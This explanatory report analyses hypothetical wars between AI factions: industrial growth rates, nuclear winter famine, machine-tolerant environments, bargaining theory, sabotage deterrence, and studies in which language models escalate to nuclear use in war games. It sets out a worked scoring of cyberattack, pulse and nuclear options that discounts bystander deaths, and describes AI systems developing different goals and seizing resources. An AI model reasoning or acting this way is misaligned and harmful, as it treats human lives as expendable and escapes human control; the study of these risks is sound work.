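Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical output could double roughly every year if robots and computers did all the work and industry reinvested its whole output. He used American government data on what each industry buys from the others and assumed American production methods from 2017. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), he describes two estimates from 2025, by Davidson and Hadshar and by Epoch AI, as broadly similar.

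A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. The economy could not double that quickly, because steel mills and power plants take longer to pay for themselves. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder estimated that redesigning production around cheap robot labor could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. One commenter calculated that an economy of machines one-fifth the normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster with smaller equipment.

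| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, all output reinvested | About a year | 10 years |
| Today's methods, half the output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years |
| Today's methods without fossil fuels | Between one and two years, closer to two | 15–20 years |
| Methods redesigned for robots | 4–8 months | 3–7 years |
| Machinery a fifth of normal size | About 5 weeks | About a year |

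Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an even faster case, weekly doubling, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take ten weeks.

Construction time makes very fast growth harder. If r is the growth rate without delays and new factories take a time L to start producing, the actual rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL).

If industry would double every 4.2 months without delays, a six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to 7.3 months. Making every factory twice as productive would then shorten it only to 4.9 months. The delay matters more as factories become more productive, which is one reason to doubt the fastest estimates.

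### Reasons it could take longer

Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy that has already shifted toward making machines. He expects the shift to take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and makes mostly consumer goods and services. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. A war soon after AI learned to do all human work would therefore depend mostly on existing factories.

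Chips may be harder to replicate quickly than robots. A commenter on Binder's series thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that planners could allow for long construction times by starting more factories at once. He said he had not studied the problem in detail. The objection seems serious for a faction that needs new AI chips within a year or two, since TSMC's Arizona plant took more than four years. Drones and simpler robots could use older types of chip, which may be easier to make in large numbers.

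Another commenter asked who would buy so many goods, since people can use only so many cars. A reply said that countries could have an arms race instead. Limited consumer demand would hardly slow factions at war, but shortages of energy or materials still could. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of equipment would largely exhaust the world's oil, although factories could switch to other energy sources.

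His calculations also assume that AI can do the work. A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the calculations showed that very fast growth was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is that AIs will need people for another fifty years, which would put such growth much further away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and had found no decisive evidence of it as of June 2026.

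Drexler also disputes the usual picture, arguing in his newsletter post *Toward deep automation* (2025) that the key is AI that can design machines and their production processes together, rather than AI that controls robots. If he is right, estimates based on today's factories could miss much of the possible speedup.

### Robot industry as a weapon

A robot industry can be a military advantage before it makes any weapons. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. A faction that fell behind would have reason to attack before the gap widened. But spending on weapons slows growth. Over five years, an industry that reinvested everything and doubled every year would grow 32-fold, while one that reinvested half and doubled every 20 months would grow eightfold. The faster-growing faction might still lose the war before it could use its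 larger industry.

An attack early in an industrial boom could be especially dangerous for people. Binder expects that more workers might crowd into factories then, while there are still too few robots. Those factories would be obvious targets, and many would be near towns and share the towns' power supply.

Even without fighting, a growing industry could take electricity, land and materials that people need, and its heat and pollution could damage their surroundings. A commenter on Binder's first post compared this to building factories on an alien planet whose native creatures don't matter to the builder. If the creatures occupied something useful, the builder could trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

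Robot factories are easier to stop than molecular replicators because they need visible sites, large power supplies and a steady flow of materials. A faction could still lose control of its factories if the AI systems running them developed different goals or a rival broke into their computers. Factories that it had allowed to expand and make weapons on their own could then fight for the other side. The faction would have reason to keep each factory dependent on parts or approvals from elsewhere, although this would slow growth and give its rival more supply and communication links to cut.

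## Environments that machines can withstand and people cannot

A war could make a region, or even most of the planet, unlivable for people while leaving many machines able to work there. The causes might be lingering radiation, cold and darkness from soot, poisoned air and water, or heat from industry, though some of these harm machines too.

### Lingering radiation

Most fallout from a nuclear explosion fades within weeks. The contamination that keeps people away for decades comes largely from cesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years. A reactor holds far more of it than a bomb makes. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released more than a hundred times as much cesium-137 as a 100-kiloton weapon would. A war over compute could therefore leave its longest-lasting contamination around damaged nuclear power plants, even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

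The Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of about 49,000 people near the Chernobyl plant, and it is still empty. But crews had restarted the plant's three other reactors by the end of 1987, and the last one ran until December 2000. The plant's workers commuted from a new town outside the contaminated zone. So land that is too radioactive for homes and farms can still support shift work. A faction with capable robots would need even fewer people there.

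### Cold, darkness and famine

Fires in cities produce soot, the black part of smoke that absorbs sunlight. Rain usually removes soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins about 7 kilometers above the poles and more than twice as high above the equator. Sunlight warms the sooty air, which makes it rise further. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometers between January and March 2020. Enough soot at that height would make the ground darker, colder and drier, an effect researchers call nuclear winter.

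In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row describes a war of the United States and its allies against Russia.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
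| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses the world's 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Famine kills roughly 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions do, and most of the starving live in countries that no bomb hit. Crop calories fall by 7% in the smallest case and by around 90% in the largest.

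These figures are for a world in which countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. In the smallest case, there would be enough food for everyone if it were shared evenly. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough if people also ate all the livestock feed and wasted no food at home. So in every case but the largest, most of the deaths depend on how people respond. AI factions at war might already have wrecked the ports, ships and payment systems needed to share food.

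Soot also damages the ozone layer, letting through more ultraviolet light. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. That is less than a thousandth of the number of people who would lack food. With 150 million tonnes, skin cancer deaths would fall because the soot would block much of the ultraviolet light. The estimates leave out any ultraviolet damage to crops, which could matter more.

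### How much soot would rise that high?

The famine estimates assume a given amount of soot in the stratosphere, but scientists disagree about how much would get there. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the researchers instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometers, the effects on temperature and rainfall resembled those in earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere, and much less about how that soot would affect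 the climate.

Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and that it was too short. It also left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses in a rising plume, which can lift smoke several more kilometers. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues tested a range of fuel loads and said their wind was below the firestorm threshold. They accepted that condensation needed more attention.

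The amount of fuel may matter most. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a comparison by a retired atmospheric scientist, highlights the fuel loads that each side of the debate assumed. At Livermore, another weapons laboratory, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues varied the fuel load in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). With 10 kilograms of fuel per square meter, the soot soon washed out and did not change the global climate. With 160 kilograms, 100 simultaneous fires sent soot into the stratosphere and cooled the ground. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

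Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it. The Livermore result doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found that cooling was possible.

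Real fires give mixed evidence about how much smoke a burning city would send into the stratosphere. The smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 rose to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers, around the height where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. The fire in Nagasaki burned about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because Nagasaki had less fuel and hills shielded part of the city. In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the smoke mostly stayed below about 6 kilometers. But those fires were spread across a desert and never merged into one.

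The US Congress ordered the National Academies' review of nuclear war's environmental effects in 2021. The committee ran no models of its own, did not cover fallout, and did not say which side of the scientific debate was right. It concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond, and that the uncertainty accumulates with each step. It also thought many earlier studies assumed wars that were too large. Its own scenarios use 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, assuming a country would fire about half its arsenal. It expects military planners to aim mostly at targets outside cities, where there is usually less to burn.

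Nobody seems to have modeled the soot from a nuclear war over compute. Epoch AI tracks only 99 AI data centers, so a war that used one weapon on each would be small by these standards. A data center is mostly concrete, steel and electronics, and many new ones are in the countryside. Suburban clusters, fuel depots and the city around Hsinchu's fabs would burn much better. The worst outcomes in the table would probably require nuclear-armed states to join the war and bomb each other's cities.

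### Poisoned air and water

Burning cities and broken factories would also pollute air, water and soil. The National Academies found little research on this pollution, except for fallout. A data center that recirculates its coolant and filters its air could keep running even if the nearby river were too polluted to drink from.

Chip factories need cleaner air and water than people do. A particle much smaller than a bacterium can ruin a chip, and fabs rinse wafers in water far purer than tap water. During a drought in 2021, TSMC had to truck in water. Pollution that people could live with might therefore stop a faction from making new chips while its existing servers kept running.

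### Heat from industry

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. By the figure Freitas used for his replicators, about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat would warm the Earth by 4°C. That is 500 times today's energy use, and since

log₂(500) ≈ 9,

industry would reach it after nine doublings. This would take nine years if industry doubled every year, and three to six years at Binder's faster rates. Two more doublings would bring the heat to four times that level. This is one way that developing at full speed could wreck the human habitat, as Christiano feared.

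The calculation applies to heat from nuclear fission, nuclear fusion and fossil fuels. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so an industry that ran on them would add much less heat but need a lot of land.

Heat kills people when the air is too hot and humid for sweat to cool them. The usual measure is the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer covered in damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a healthy person at rest would die within hours, and the practical limit is probably several degrees lower. A cooling tower can bring water to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, and some new AI servers can use cooling water at 45°C, so these servers could keep working on a day that killed everyone outdoors.

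### Extinction as a by-product

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible AI-caused extinctions by who, if anyone, intends to kill. One of its scenarios is an extinction that nobody intends. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and robots become common and gain legal rights. Around 2030, robots take over most paid work and become the main consumers, so people have little to trade and little voting power. Landowners in more and more regions then find that solar panels and machine infrastructure pay better than crops. In some places, pollution that harms only people rises. People protest, and machines kill the few who turn violent. Within a few years, most of the rest have starved or died of other side effects.

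Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and the date is far earlier than Lee would accept. The land requirement is also a weak point. Solar panels that supplied all of today's electricity would cover roughly 175,000 square kilometers, an area equal to about 1% of the world's cropland. Electricity use would have to double six or seven times before panels needed as much land as all cropland, and desert land is usually sunnier and cheaper than farmland.

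In a war, a faction that needs power at once might take the flat, cleared land next to its grid and factories, which is often farmland, without having to outbid the farmers. It would also have less reason to pay for pollution controls. Governments and voters, who have years to object in the story, might have only weeks. But solar farms are easy to bomb, and a war that kept destroying them would slow the expansion that takes the land.

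Another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories begins with a war between countries. Drone fleets defend borders under fixed rules for retaliation, each response triggers the next, and the machines can keep fighting as the people they were defending die out. They class this as intentional killing because someone meant to kill at least some people at the start. A war between AI factions could combine the two stories, with the fighting killing some people and the war industry starving others.

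### What has stopped machines in places people can't go

The machines that broke down on the Chernobyl roof were working among pieces of the reactor's core, where radiation reached roughly 100 gray per hour in the worst spots. In about two and a half minutes there, a person would receive a dose that kills half of the people exposed to it. A West German police robot failed almost at once. Soviet machines based on lunar rovers cleared some debris before rubble, cables and radiation stopped them too. More than 3,000 soldiers then finished the job with shovels, most of them working a single shift of a minute or two.

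An ordinary chip might have worked on that roof for an hour or so before the accumulated radiation dose ruined it. People did better because there were thousands of them and each could do a minute's useful work without getting stuck. A faction could use cheap robots in the same way if it had enough of them.

Robots kept failing for years at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011. One became stranded that October when its cable failed. In 2015 a shape-changing robot stalled inside a reactor's containment vessel after about 10 meters, and its operators abandoned a second when radiation degraded a camera they needed to get it out. In 2017 debris jammed a track on another. That year a swimming robot photographed what looked like melted fuel, and in 2024 a remote-controlled device brought out the first sample, less than a gram of the about 880 tonnes in the reactors.

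Rubble and cables caused several of the robot losses at Fukushima. A data center doesn't have to move past such obstacles, and the radiation in a typical fallout zone is far weaker. Robots repairing the data center would have an easier job than the Fukushima robots did, unless an attack brought down the building.

Outside the most extreme environments, a machine's power supply and upkeep matter more than the air around it. The Mars rover Opportunity landed in 2004 for a 90-day mission and worked for over 14 years on a planet where a person without a suit would soon lose consciousness. It stopped transmitting in June 2018, when a dust storm blocked sunlight from its solar panels. The rover Curiosity, which is powered by heat from decaying plutonium, kept working through the same storm.

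In the first couple of years of a severe nuclear winter, soot would cut the sunlight reaching the ground by about 75%, and rainfall would drop about 58%, a climate modeler told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Solar panels, which supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, would lose most of their output, and hydroelectric dams would run low. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) raises the concern that even the slight dimming from deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would force countries to build more solar capacity.

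Coal, gas and nuclear plants don't need sunlight, but they need fuel, cooling water and protection from the kind of cold that shut down Texas power plants in 2021. Ice can block the pipes that draw cooling water from rivers, and summer diesel clogs filters not far below freezing. Cold air would help cool the chips.

Dust and corrosion damage machines more slowly. Soot in the racks may have ruined many of Yandex's servers, and salt or acidic smoke corrodes electrical contacts. Sealing the servers can prevent much of this. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule of dry nitrogen on the seabed off Scotland, and they failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things both helped.

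Hardware in a sealed capsule still wears out. If AI chips last five to seven years, a faction that could no longer make them would lose most of its compute within a decade. The soot from a large war might take about as long to clear. A ruined environment would therefore favor machines only if some of the mines, chemical plants and fabs that supply them survived, or if the faction could rebuild them.

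### Why a ruined environment might not deter an AI faction

Some scientists think nuclear winter should deter a country from striking first, even if its enemy couldn't strike back. The soot would cut the attacker's own harvests, so its people might starve even after it won. According to Ross, these scientists call this self-assured destruction, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar argument in the 1980s.

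The argument that famine would deter an attacker assumes that the attacker has people to feed. A government that loses most of its population has lost what it was defending, and perhaps its own leaders' lives. A faction with fewer human dependents loses less. If robots did all its work, the failure of the world's crops would harm it only to the extent that it valued people or had allies who starved, so threatening it with famine would do little to deter it. The threat might still work on a state that hosted the faction's data centers, as long as the state could switch them off.

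The danger would be greatest if only one faction could operate without people. That faction could accept a nuclear winter, but its rival could not, because the engineers it relied on would be short of food. The self-sufficient faction might then risk attacks on cities, or on reactors upwind of farmland, that a government would avoid.

But a faction still needs working infrastructure, and today it would also need people. Much of the chip industry is in places that import food. Taiwan and Japan each grow well under half of the calories their people eat, so an end to the grain trade could starve the engineers who run the most advanced fabs, even if no bombs fell near them. The same war would probably cut off fuel and spare parts. A faction that depended on tens of millions of workers would have strong reasons to keep harvests and trade going.

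Those reasons protect the workers more than everyone else. Suppose a faction needed 40 million workers and gave each the survival ration in the famine study, 1,911 calories a day. At about 3,400 calories per kilogram of grain, they would eat about 8 million tonnes a year. The world normally stores 800 to 900 million tonnes of grain. A faction that seized a few percent of it could feed those workers and their families for a year, and would have reason to guard the granaries against everyone else.

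## How an AI faction would choose its weapons

An AI faction choosing a weapon would mainly have to weigh the chance of disabling its rival and the value of whatever it could capture intact against the damage to its own assets and the retaliation that follows.

### A worked example

Suppose a faction values disabling its rival at 100 points. The score of an attack is then

score = P × (100 + K) − D − R,

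where P is the chance that the attack disables the rival, K is the value of the chips and power plants captured in working order, D is the damage to the faction's own assets, and R is the expected cost of retaliation. A score of zero means the attack is no better than doing nothing. A faction that only wants denial, or that couldn't hold the sites afterwards, sets K to zero.

The values of P, K, D and R in the table are invented, and so is the number of deaths from the cyberattack. The estimate of deaths from the pulse is based on applying the death rate from Puerto Rico's long blackout to the whole United States. The estimate for the nuclear strike is based on ten 100-kiloton air bursts over suburbs as dense as Ashburn, Virginia.

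| | Cyberattack | Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear strike on ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disabling the rival (P) | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Value captured intact (K) | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Damage to own assets (D) | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Retaliation (R) | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| Bystander deaths | 1,000 | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| **Score for denial** | 30 | 25 | **55** |
| **Score for capture** | **66** | 61 | 55 |
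| Score for denial, with a weight on lives | **30** | −35 | 3 |
| Score for capture, with a weight on lives | **66** | 1 | 3 |

The nuclear strike ranks first by a wide margin under denial because it is the most likely to work. The cyberattack ranks first under capture because it leaves the chips usable, but its lead is small. The pulse would overtake it if the pulse's chance of success rose from 60% to 64%.

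The last two rows subtract one point for every 5,000 bystander deaths. A faction with these values would still kill up to 500,000 people to be sure of disabling its rival, but it would prefer the cyberattack for either aim. The pulse is the most selective of the three against machines at the moment of attack, but it does worst for denial because so many people die in the blackout.

The nuclear strike loses its lead under denial once the faction counts roughly 10,000 deaths as a loss of one point. The slight concern for people that Greenblatt describes could be far too weak for that, in which case it would only decide between options with nearly equal scores. If the rival depended on human workers and the attacker didn't, the attacker might even count some deaths as a gain.

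A faction could also try the cyberattack first and use nuclear weapons only if it failed. Under denial, and with no weight on lives, this plan scores 30 + 0.6 × 55 = 63, higher than starting with the nuclear strike. It also cuts expected deaths from 260,000 to about 157,000. But a failed cyberattack would warn the rival, which might move its weights or strike back. If the warning reduced the nuclear strike's chance of success from 90% to less than about 77%, starting with the nuclear strike would score higher.

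### When attacking is easier than defending

Offense dominance means that attacking is cheaper or easier than defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of its effects in a 1978 article. He argued that offense has the advantage if a country must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, or if striking first works better than waiting to be attacked.

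Jervis also asked whether countries can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. A fortress can't be used to invade, so building one need not alarm neighboring countries. He thought the most dangerous world was one in which offense has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. AI factions might well be in that world. An AI that finds software flaws can patch them or exploit them, and more compute helps with both.

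Beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can matter as much as the actual balance. Many European generals in 1914 expected attacks to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches held up their armies for years.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance can change as both sides invest more, even if the technology stays the same. In some kinds of conflict, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Software flaws show how. Suppose a rival's system has ten serious flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability q. The defender patches what it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The attacker's chance is

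1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI systems could find nearly every software flaw, defenders could be safer than they are now, provided they installed patches in time and didn't keep adding new flaws. Defense against nuclear weapons is harder because one warhead is enough to destroy a site. If a defense had a 90% chance of stopping each warhead, at least one of ten would still get through about 65% of the time.

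Some people doubt that new technology shifts the balance between attack and defense much. They point out that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overrun the internet. Sequencing a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a visible rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. One proposed explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it takes, and a hacker must protect its own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier may help neither side much.

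The critics reply that cannons made castles obsolete, and that machine guns and barbed wire strengthened defenders until tanks helped attackers again. Deaths in war also depend on politics, wealth and medicine, so they could stay level even if the military balance changed a lot. A lone attacker can also kill far more people in a few minutes than one could in 1400.

The argument that attackers must also defend applies to AI factions, since each would have data centers to guard. The need to guard them would restrain a faction less if most of its compute were hidden or out of its rival's reach. The flat trend in war deaths isn't very comforting, because it includes the two world wars.

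### A short exchange or heavier weapons?

If attacking were easy and light weapons were enough, a war might last only days. One faction would break into its rival's networks and send drones against the rival's known data centers, and most of the harm to people would come from lost services and damaged substations. This would be among the least deadly kinds of AI war for bystanders.

Easy attacks would also make war more likely. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, suggest that vulnerable AI infrastructure could tempt countries to attack because hitting data centers alone might do great damage. They also describe a "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure on the owner of powerful but vulnerable military AI. Two factions under that pressure might each attack on weak evidence that the other was about to. Weapons that cut the deaths in each war to a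 tenth would make people no safer if wars became ten times as frequent.

An exchange would be short only if the loser couldn't recover using copies of itself and chips elsewhere. If the first strike didn't prevent that recovery, both factions would still have weapons, and neither could protect the power plants it shared with nearby cities.

Offense dominance could also lead to heavier weapons, because it gives owners a reason to bury their sites, which are then harder to destroy. A faction that expected only one good chance to strike might choose the attack most likely to work. In the example, that is the nuclear strike, even though a cyberattack is available and would kill far fewer people.

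Strong defenses would not necessarily protect bystanders. Two factions that couldn't reach each other's computers might spend years cutting power lines and blocking shipments of fuel and parts, which people also need. The worst case for people seems to be that only heavy weapons work and the side that uses them first gains a large advantage.

### Why the factions might not fight

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on how to divide it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to conflict between AI and people. Most of his analysis also applies to two AI factions.

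In one of Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. Goldstein concentrates on three reasons why they might fail to agree on such a division.

**Information failures.** The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56% of the original resources by fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. At this level of destruction, bargaining breaks down once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

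Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between AI and people because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may reason very differently. Two AI factions might reason more alike, especially if they descended from similar models, but they would still find it hard to prove their strength. If a faction revealed the software flaw behind its best cyberattack, its rival could patch it. Each side would therefore have to take the other's claims partly on trust, even though both would have a reason to bluff.

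**Power shifts.** A deal that is fair today may not last if one side is growing faster. Suppose two factions are equal now, but one doubles its industry every six months and the other every year. After a year, the faster faction has two-thirds of the combined industry. If the odds of winning match those shares, the slower faction's expected gain from war falls from 40% to about 27%. The slower faction might attack now because the faster one can't credibly promise to keep offering it 40%.

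Goldstein notes that sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous, because rivals can sometimes adjust a bargain step by step when power shifts gradually. He expects AI abilities to jump. Some prizes also give their holder more power, as high ground does for an army. In a war over compute, chip factories are an example, because whoever gets them can build more chips and then demand further concessions.

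**Missing focal points.** Even after fighting starts, both sides may prefer to limit it. A focal point is a conspicuous line that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Goldstein gives these payoffs for a choice between limited and total war, with the faction's own payoff first:

| | Rival limits the war | Rival fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
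| **Faction limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Faction fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best by limiting the war if it expects the other to do the same. With these numbers, a faction should choose limits only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to choose them too.

Goldstein argues that limits on warfare usually need some symmetry. Armies spare the enemy's civilians partly to protect their own, and an AI may have no civilians to protect. Two AI factions would be more alike than an AI and a country. Both would have backups, data centers and a need for chips, so they might agree to spare stored weights or chip factories. But neither would automatically have a reason to ask the other to spare people. The limits easiest to agree on could protect the machines but not human bystanders, unless both factions depended on human workers or had human allies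 who demanded protection.

AI systems might be better than governments at making believable promises, perhaps by letting each other inspect their code. But a faction could show one copy of its code and run another, so inspections would also have to cover the chips that run it. The bargaining model gives a reason to doubt that two AI factions would fight, though this reason is weakest if their power is changing quickly.

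### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might try to prevent a war by threatening to attack data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War nuclear standoff. They argue that any country close to dominating the world through AI, or to losing control of its AI, should expect rivals to disable its project first.

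They arrange the possible attacks from mildest to most severe:

1. Spies read the AI developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, steal the weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants, or delete code.
4. Missiles or other physical weapons hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
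5. Countries attack many data centers at once or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want countries to get better at cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones. They also want rivals to explain beforehand what each kind of attack would mean, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. Inspections could show which sites only run consumer services.

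"Superintelligence Strategy" advises building large AI data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire. This would also help in a war between AI factions, though distance protects people better from explosions than from blackouts.

The scheme depends on data centers staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their sites. They say that burying a data center could take three to five times as long as building it normally and push total costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. The Emirati plan to put some sites inside mountains suggests that owners who have seen data centers bombed may not accept such an agreement.

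The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a government would have to guess from spying when a rival's training run had become too dangerous. Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this scheme calls for sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone, which rewards acting early. A false alarm could then start the war the scheme was meant to prevent. Sabotage might also delay a developer with good backups by only a few months, and each further attempt would risk retaliation.

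An AI faction could be harder to deter than a government, since it might have compute on several continents and place no value on any city's residents. Two factions might still deter each other if each could find most of the other's compute. If they couldn't, the attacks they could still threaten would mainly harm people.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have started to test how AI systems behave in war games. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each game. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to a full nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

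Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their militaries. These models are now old, and the researchers presented the study as a proof of concept, not a full assessment of the risk.

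In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced, without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

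At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95% of the games. A summary from Payne's university, King's College London, titled *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes, but Payne gives the figure for actual use. At least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear attack in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

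GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions, including complete surrender.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much more restrained answers by asking single multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8–22% of responses.

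| Study | What the models did | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight countries for 14 turns | 0–0.2% of actions for four models; about 7% for GPT-4 without safety training |
| Payne | Led two rival superpowers | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered single questions | Under 2% of responses about escalation |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. GPT-5.2, which took part in both 2026 studies, did so in 64%. Game length seems to explain only part of the gap. The deadlines, the accidents and the presence of an opponent probably explain some of the rest.

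There are good reasons not to read these results as forecasts. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial." The models played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, and the rules rewarded winning territory, so a model that escalated may have been playing its character well. The answers were also inconsistent. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

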